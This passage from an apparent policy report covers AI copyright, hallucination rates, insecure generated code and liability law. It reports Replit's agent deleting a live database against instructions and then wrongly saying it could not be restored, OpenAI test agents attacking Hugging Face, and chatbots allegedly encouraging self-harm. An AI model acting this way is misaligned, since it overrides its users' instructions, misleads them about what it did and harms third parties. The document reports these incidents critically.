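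The main free-speech objection is that officials decide what counts as neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of models, and a later president could name a different one. A developer is also unlikely to train a separate model for the government, so a purchasing rule can change what everyone else receives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said the government may not force private platforms to present its preferred mix of views. The government has more freedom when it chooses what to buy, which makes the order easier to defend than a general mandate.

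The order is far less coercive than China's rules, because a company can decline federal contracts and publish whatever model it likes. Agencies would get most of the benefit by requiring suppliers to disclose their instructions to the model and their results on paired tests, and no official would have to decide which opinions are biased.

### Copyright in the EU

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's requirements for a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

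In the Commission's template for the summary, developers list the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. They do not have to list individual works. A novelist can therefore learn that a developer took content from a certain website but usually not whether it used her book. A full list would be enormous and reveal trade secrets, but without more detail the summary is mainly a starting point for a lawsuit or licence negotiation.

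EU law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the code for general-purpose models promise to obey robots.txt, the file that lists what automated collectors should leave alone on a website. They also promise not to bypass paywalls, to exclude known piracy sites, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to accept complaints. Meta and xAI did not sign this chapter.

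Opt-outs work less well when copies of a work spread to other sites. A photographer can reserve the rights on her own site, but she does not control the robots.txt file of a newspaper that reprints her picture.

### Court rulings on training and copying

American law has no equivalent summary, and developers in the United States rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, but that keeping a library of millions of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys a book, scans it and trains on it owes the author nothing beyond the purchase price.

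Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had offered poor evidence of harm to their sales. He suggested that other authors could win by showing that a model floods the market with competing books. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so developers can cite these decisions but cannot be sure that other judges will follow them.

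European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 the London High Court held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, whose models had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. If higher courts adopt that view, publishing a model's weights could count as distributing every work it has memorised.

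How much a model memorises varies widely. A 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues tested open-weight models with passages from books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to have a better than even chance of producing the next 50 tokens word for word, but it had memorised most other books far less. Models can therefore store some of their training data, but they don't store all of it.

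Much public code is free to use if the user keeps the author's name and licence. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, alleging that the coding assistant Copilot reproduced their code without either. The trial judge dismissed the claims about missing copyright notices because the programmers had not shown identical copies, and asked an appeals court to decide whether such claims require them. The judge allowed a claim for breach of the licences to proceed.

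GitHub offers a filter that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters or more of public code. This is an easy-to-use safeguard against verbatim copying, and a company that ships software has good reason to switch it on. But if a model renames the variables and keeps everything else, the filter will usually miss the copy.

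## Wrong answers and faulty code

A model can cause harm that nobody intended, for example by giving a voter the wrong deadline or deleting a company's database. Filters and account checks do little to prevent this, because the request is innocent and the wrong answer usually looks correct.

### Why fluent models make things up

Pre-training adjusts a model to produce text that is likely to follow the text before it. A model learns grammar well this way because grammar has patterns, but it learns facts without a pattern badly, such as the birthday of a town councillor mentioned on only one web page. It can still produce a wrong date in the right format, in a sentence that reads as fluently as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that some such errors are a statistical consequence of training, since a model that cannot tell true statements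 from false ones will produce both.

Post-training could make models admit uncertainty, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and honesty earns none. Suppose a test instead deducted three points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right would then earn

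p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change the scoring of its main existing tests in this direction. Human raters add to the problem, because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes.

Better scoring would not remove every error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can avoid false output on all possible inputs. The proof doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong on the questions people ask. The SHS paper also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right, an ability developers could build on.

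### What an average score hides

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

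The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one model had got it wrong, so the results exaggerate how often these models fail in ordinary use. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

The drop from about 97% to 86% is close to what chance alone would produce. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would answer four questions in a row correctly about 89% of the time (0.97^4). At the same accuracy per step, an agent that needed 20 correct steps to process an insurance claim would succeed only about 54% of the time.

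Errors can also cluster in one subject. Suppose 98% of the questions a chatbot receives are easy and it answers 99.5% of them correctly, while the other 2% concern local rules and it answers 70% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 98.9%, but someone who asks only about local rules gets a wrong answer 30% of the time. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer reduces random errors but does little about clustered ones, because the model tends to repeat them.

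### Voting questions before the midterms

Voting rules are local and change often. Before the November 2026 US elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven chatbots common voter questions about 63 contested races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that they analysed 151,872 answers and found significant gaps between those in English and those in Spanish.

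In October's data, 13.9% of chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The rate of wrong or outdated answers varied widely by product, from one in ten for ChatGPT to one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude.

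Anthropic replied that part of the test used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Even if Anthropic is right, a newspaper that builds a voter guide on the API could publish the same mistakes. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

In a separate NPR experiment, reporters got four of five chatbots to list candidates for them, often by saying they were in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the experiment was unrepresentative of how voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic likewise said that requests for voting recommendations made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one September week.

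Chatbots have probably improved since 2024, when testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of their election answers inaccurate, though the questions and graders differed. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead. He also asked what voters would use if they had no chatbot. The 13.9% figure doesn't show whether chatbots do better or worse than the alternatives, because it has no comparison group of voters who looked up the rules another way.

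### News, law and medicine

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. Accuracy varies by product. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* cites accuracy scores from the company Forum AI that range from 91.1% for ChatGPT to 57.1% for Grok.

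Some legal research tools look up real cases before answering, which should prevent the invented judgments that have embarrassed lawyers in court. Stanford researchers tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and found that they gave false or misleadingly sourced answers to 17% to 33% of questions. Looking up cases helps, but a model can still misread a real case or cite it for something it does not establish. The tested versions date from 2024, so the rates are probably lower now.

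A medical chatbot's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how much it helps patients, so a regulator who wants to know whether it helps should test it with patients. A randomised British trial of 2024 models, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever source they liked. Users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which did well on simulated cases, avoided part of this problem by asking its own questions.

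### Security flaws in generated code

A program can do everything the client asked and still be unsafe. A login page may accept the right password and reject wrong ones, yet reveal the whole customer list to someone who types a database command into the name field. Ordinary tests miss this flaw because they check only that the program does what it should.

The security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 short programming tasks in 2025 and found a known type of security flaw in 45% of the results. Larger models did not do clearly better. Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, and its tasks made these flaws easy to introduce.

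*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) used 200 realistic requests for new features in open-source projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%, so about five in six of its working solutions had a security flaw. The researchers chose requests on which human programmers had also introduced flaws, so the figure doesn't show that the agent was worse than people. Claude 4 Sonnet is also several generations old.

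Models fabricate parts of programs as well as facts. Programmers usually import packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from public collections. *We Have a Package for You!* (2025) found that at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. A program that relies on a nonexistent package usually fails to run, but an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. A coding tool can prevent most of these problems with little effort by checking each name against a list of established packages.

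### Agents with access to live systems

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit apologised and began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

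The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system two months earlier, interrupting a cost-tracking service in one Chinese region for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions rather than AI, but both could be at fault, since the permissions allowed the agent to cause the damage.

In both cases, limiting access would have worked better than giving an instruction. The model could fail to follow Lemkin's order not to change anything, but an agent cannot delete a live database without the password to it. Reports like these don't show how often such accidents happen, because companies seldom publish small ones and nobody counts the tasks that go well.

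### What a machine-checked proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so the method suits an unreliable author such as a language model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

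Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. A proof covers every input within its limits, whereas this kind of testing can find crashes only on the inputs it tries. The work also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

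According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points at which a test program calls a library, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of chip and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs do not cover functions that the test programs never call, and they do not show that the output is right, since an invoice library could add sales tax twice without crashing.

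To prove that an invoice is correct, someone must first define a correct invoice in mathematical terms. A poor definition makes the proof worthless. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the definition requires only that the result not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

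They also reproduced a published method for generating verified code. The checker accepted 99.1% of its programs on one set of tasks, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately defined requirement, and 94.7% stated no requirement on the result. Their own method always ties the proof to such a requirement, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. A law or contract that requires "verified" code should therefore state which property must be verified.

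In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification, consider writing these definitions of correct behavior the new bottleneck. A no-crash requirement avoids that bottleneck because the same definition works for every library. As recently as May, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) described verified code as too expensive for most commercial software. Anthropic's project makes a no-crash requirement realistic for widely used libraries, but it helps much less with a company's own billing rules.

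### Possible duties

| Duty | Who can carry it out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | The developer in its own app, the deployer in its product | Very little money, but users stop noticing them |
| Accuracy standard | The deployer for a defined task, the developer for published tests | Expert grading of answers |
| Ban on posing as a professional | Both | Little, unless it also bans advice |
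| Correction of personal data | Mainly the developer | Lost answers about other people with the same name |
| Testing and review of code | The coding tool's developer for tests, the deployer for review | Computing and programmers' time |
| Security duties on the seller | Whoever sells the software, usually a deployer | Repairs for years after the sale |

Chatbots commonly display a line saying that they can make mistakes, but the same line under every answer does not help users tell which answers are wrong. Specific warnings are more useful, but they have become rarer in medicine. Sonali Sharma and colleagues found in 2025 that the share of models' answers to medical questions with a disclaimer had fallen from 26% in 2022 to about 1%. For voting questions, a link to the state election office would be easy to add and would give users somewhere to check the answer.

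### Posing as a professional

Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The rule is easy to follow and prevents a deception that benefits no honest user. The deployer has to comply too, because a shop or clinic can instruct a model to call itself a doctor. Ordinary consumer law already covers some cases. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission completed an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 after it advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing it against a human lawyer.

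Some states restrict the advice that AI may give. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* describes laws in Illinois and Nevada that prohibit AI from providing professional mental health care, though licensed therapists may use it for paperwork. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human and do not sell or share users' personal information. A Virginia bill would have barred chatbots from providing many licensed services, including dentistry and landscape architecture.

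These broader bans do much more harm, because many people who lose a chatbot's advice will get no professional advice in its place. They are also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may discuss a user's anxiety while helping with a job application. Utah's approach seems better until there is good evidence that the advice leaves people worse off than their real alternatives would.

### Why a general accuracy standard is hard to write

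A law could require a model to be right 98% of the time, but whether a model passes would depend on the mix of questions the test's writers choose. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of everyday questions and 20% of questions about local law. If local law makes up 5% of the test, the model's error rate is just under 2% and it passes. If local law makes up half, the error rate is 10.5% and it fails. A regulator could test a translation tool on a fair sample of its typical tasks, but a general-purpose model has no typical set of tasks to sample.

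Many requests, such as those for a poem or for advice about a quarrel, also have no single right answer. As with filters, a standard would have to cap needless refusals as well as errors. It would also have to treat a wrong drug dose as more serious than a wrong film date.

Testing every subject separately would be expensive. With 1,000 answers per subject, a measured error rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs ten minutes to check each answer, testing one subject costs about $17,000. For 50 subjects in ten languages, the total is about $8.3 million, and much of the work needs repeating for each new model. A leading developer could afford this, but most others could not.

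Standards work better for a defined task. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and suppliers will have to state that level in the instructions for use. The supplier of a hospital's triage system, for example, can test it on real cases. Legislators could treat some uses of general-purpose chatbots the same way. Questions about voting deadlines have official answers, so an election office could check the chatbots' answers every week. For other uses, developers could publish error rates by subject and language, along with consistency scores and refusal rates, and let deployers decide what is good enough for their use.

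### Correcting false statements about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. An engineer can correct a database by changing one entry but cannot edit a model's weights that way. In a 2024 complaint, the Austrian privacy group noyb said OpenAI had told a public figure that it could block his data from appearing but not correct a false date of birth. In 2025, noyb filed another complaint after ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of his children.

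To stop a model from repeating a false statement about a person, a developer can filter the person's name, supply correct information with each request, or retrain the model. A filter is easy to add but crude, because it also blocks answers about other people with the same name. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-sentence at certain names, including that of a law professor it had earlier falsely accused. Looking up a current source usually works better, but the model needs web access. A reasonable rule would require the developer to stop the false statement from recurring and to test the correction with differently worded questions, but would let the developer choose the method. The deployer can correct its own documents and pass complaints on to the developer. Liability law determines whether the person can also claim damages.

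### Testing, review and the seller's responsibility

The developer of a coding tool can run security tests automatically before handing over a program, which takes mostly computing time. Human review costs far more. At 400 lines an hour and $100 an hour, reviewing 10,000 lines takes 25 hours and costs $2,500, while an agent may write them in an afternoon. Review is already the slow step for many teams, and requiring it for every line would probably lead to hurried approvals. Mandatory review is better reserved for code that handles payments, medical devices or other people's personal data, and for changes an agent cannot undo.

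The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes the manufacturer of the finished product responsible for its security, whether a person or a model wrote the code. From December 2027, manufacturers must assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026, they have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The European Commission estimated total compliance costs at about €29 billion, or 2% of the market's turnover.

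It makes sense to place this duty on the seller, who knows what the product does and can choose between more tests, a human reviewer and a formal proof. The model's developer usually never sees the finished product. But the Act leaves out most standalone web services and non-commercial open-source software. A shopkeeper who builds a booking site with a coding agent may sell no software and not know how to check the site. For such users, only the company that runs the coding tool can provide safe defaults, such as separate test and live databases, backups the agent cannot delete, and a security scan before the site goes online.

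## Who pays when a model causes harm

Liability law lets people who have been harmed sue the company responsible and, if they win, collect damages. It works as a safeguard because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, including kinds that legislators did not foresee. That incentive depends on victims being able to prove their case and collect the money, and general-purpose models make both difficult.

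### Negligence and its arithmetic

Most American injury suits rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and broke it, causing their loss. A driver owes a duty to everyone on the road, but courts seldom require anyone to prevent someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship, such as a therapist's with a patient. OpenAI relies on this limit in a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

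To decide whether a company was careless, courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year on isolating its test agents, and this would cut the yearly chance of a $200 million loss from 3% to 1%. The precaution saves

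(0.03 − 0.01) × $200 million = $4 million

a year on average. That is twice what it costs, so leaving it out is careless.

The formula is much less useful when nobody can estimate the chance of a loss. This precaution is worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly chance of the loss by at least one percentage point. An expert who thinks the chance would fall from 3% to 2.5% values the precaution at $1 million and would call the omission reasonable. If another expert disagrees and there is no record of past losses, a jury can't tell who is right, and the victim loses because the victim has to prove carelessness. A developer may even benefit from avoiding tests, since it then leaves less evidence of what it should have known.

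Courts then rely on rougher evidence, such as what competitors do and whether the company had been warned. A company can be liable even if it followed common practice. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company liable for lacking radios that could have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. A developer's published safety framework could also count against it if it skipped a test the framework promised.

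### Defective products and causation

Product liability concerns the product itself more than the care its maker took. A product can be defective because of its design or because the seller failed to warn of a danger. To prove a design defect, the victim usually has to show that a safer design was feasible or that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect.

Courts have long hesitated to treat words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court distinguished the ideas in a book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. A chatbot resembles both, since it produces text, as a book does, but its developer can also redesign it to end a dangerous conversation.

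Causation is often harder to prove than a defect. The person suing must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defect. Suppose a chatbot's defective design raises the number of suicides in a group of vulnerable users from 100 to 150. The chance that the defect caused any one of these deaths is one in three, so on statistics alone all 150 families would lose, even though the defect caused 50 of the deaths. If the defect had raised the number to 250, the chance would be 60%, and all 250 families could win.

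Chat logs can break this deadlock because they are evidence about one person. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of her ex-boyfriend, an alleged stalker, and kept his account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A court can therefore sometimes act before the worst harm happens, but only if someone knows enough to sue.

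### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

In the first major American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, died by suicide. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Legal Newsline reported.

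The parties settled in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court had not reached the merits and that it remained open whether the chatbot was a product. *Garcia* therefore shows only that such a claim can survive an early challenge.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI has replied that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI can cite those messages as attempts to help, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected danger and let the conversations continue. According to Mondaq, this case and *Garcia* have tested these theories only at the pleading stage, before a court weighs the evidence.

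Other families have filed similar suits. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and explained methods of self-harm. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, which concerns the suicide of a 23-year-old. His family blames the upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Coordination lets families share evidence about such design decisions, but each must still prove what caused its own loss.

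The court later added a suit on behalf of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop a parallel federal suit, which alleges that ChatGPT confirmed the son's belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI can hardly accuse Adams of breaking its terms of use, because the conversations were her son's.

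Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a suit from October 2026 in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame ChatGPT for designing a schedule to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive. If they can prove that she followed the schedule, causation will be easier to show than in a case about months of conversation.

### Free speech and Section 230

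Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Judge Conway replied that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage". But she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. She also let claims proceed against Google over its alleged part in developing the technology.

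The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory and points out that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. The critics have a good point, because developers shape what their models express and people read it as they read other text. But constitutional protection would not end every case, since courts award damages for defamation and fraud even though both consist of speech. Protection would matter most in a suit over a dangerous idea, and less in one over a missing age check or crisis protocol.

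Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In September 2026, Google used it to defeat a suit over fraudulent apps in its store because other companies had made the apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. This protection does not cover content that the service helped to create, and a chatbot writes its own sentences. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not protect generative AI.

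Courts have barely tested whether Section 230 protects companies from claims over what their models write. The defendants in *Garcia* did not rely on it, so Judge Conway did not rule on it. Plaintiffs also argue, as in social media litigation, that a feature such as persistent memory is the company's own design, whoever wrote the words. In the social media litigation, a California judge again rejected the Section 230 defence in November 2025 and sent claims about harm to young users to trial (Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). A chatbot that repeats a defamatory restaurant review word for word is a harder case. A sensible rule would protect the company when its model quotes the review accurately, but not when the model adds a false accusation.

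### Invented facts about real people

OpenAI won an early defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia in 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document, and the summary contained made-up accusations against the radio host Mark Walters. The journalist had seen several disclaimers and received fictional answers before, so the court found that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact.

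Google has had less success in court. Its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, included a claim that the author Jimmy Keene was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let Keene proceed with claims over three of four statements, as Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports. The judge reasoned that a person searching for Keene's net worth wants facts and has no reason to doubt a summary with a source. This is a sound reason to treat search summaries differently from chatbots, and it means that a company whose chatbot carries a warning may still be liable for its search summaries.

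In July a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit against Google over its chatbot's false accusations of sexual assault, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He had dropped a similar suit against Meta. American public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This standard is hard to apply to a model's output because no employee reads it before the user does. Starbuck relies partly on the chatbot's claim that Google engineered it to be biased against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this theory, which the judge called sensational but would not reject before seeing evidence. The chatbot's claim is weak evidence, since a model that makes false accusations can also make false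 statements about how it was built. A plaintiff would do better to complain to the company first and sue if the error recurs, because the company would then have known about it.

A Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own content and temporarily barred the company from repeating false claims that tied two publishers to scams (Moody, 2026, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*).

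### When an agent does the damage

A deployer cannot escape liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for the wrong information its website's chatbot had given about refunds. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That argument would be unlikely to help a furniture shop whose assistant promised a refund.

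Deployers also face claims that have little to do with a model's answers. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) counts 30 suits in 2025 alleging that a website's chatbot recorded visitors without proper consent, up from two in 2021. California's wiretap law allows $5,000 per violation, so 1,000 recorded conversations could cost a deployer $5 million even if nobody lost any money.

Hacking law fits AI agents poorly. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose agent shops on users' behalf, under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. On August 4, 2026, an appeals court lifted an order that had kept the agent off Amazon's site, because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). Masnick's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the court called the agent "a tool, not a person". The ruling helps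 developers when a customer directs the agent, but it helps OpenAI less with the Hugging Face attack, because those agents came from OpenAI's own test.

Criminal charges over that attack look unlikely because the statute punishes intentional access. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes a former Justice Department official who doubts that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intention to the company. A negligence claim does not require intention, and after July 2026 a developer would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. But many states limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, the kind most break-ins cause.

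Hugging Face's chief executive said on July 31 that the company would not sue for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). By late September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, adds that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

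### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He calls the company a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public. He also alleges that it misled people about its safety, which would break the state's Unfair Competition Law. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

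*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. That is a weak answer to the claim of foreseeability, because a careful company prepares for a widely known problem, but it may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors.

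Unlike a private victim, California doesn't have to show that a particular person suffered a large loss, and it has little reason to accept money in exchange for silence. But the suit's nuisance claim is uncertain. In November a California appeals court refused to revive nuisance and negligence claims by four school districts against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The deception claim looks safer because it rests on comparing OpenAI's promises with its conduct.

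Other states had sued OpenAI before this, mostly over conversations with its models. The Florida Attorney General filed the first state suit in June, against both the company and Sam Altman, and by November at least eight states had sued. None of these suits has yet led to a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

### Proposals to change the rules

With the precaution in the earlier example, there is still a 1% chance each year of a $200 million loss, which is an expected cost of $2 million a year. The main proposals differ on who would bear that cost.

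| Rule | What the victim must prove | Who bears the remaining $2 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness and causation | Victims, if the company took the precaution |
| Statutory duty of care | Carelessness and causation | Victims, if the company took the precaution |
| Safe harbour after an audit | Usually that an exception applies | Victims |
| Strict liability | Causation | The company |
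| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the underlying rule requires | The insurer, up to the policy limit, if the company is liable |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect and causation, with some help | The company, if the product was defective |

**A statutory duty of care** would establish that a developer owes care to strangers. The Senate draft from September includes such a duty for catastrophic risks, according to Stan. Courts would still have to decide how much care is enough, and the clause would do little for victims if only the government could enforce it. States are concentrating on chatbots. In April, 25 of them were considering laws to make companies liable for failing to protect users, and three had enacted one (Hanson, 2026, *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws*).

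**A safe harbour** protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a set condition, such as passing an audit, so companies would know in advance what they must do. But if a certificate gave full immunity, a certified company that skipped the $2 million precaution would owe victims nothing unless the auditor had required it. An audit like Illinois's, which checks whether a company follows its own plan, would let developers write the terms of their own immunity. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed a "liability exemption" for AI companies. A better version would presume that a certified company was careful and let the victim prove otherwise.

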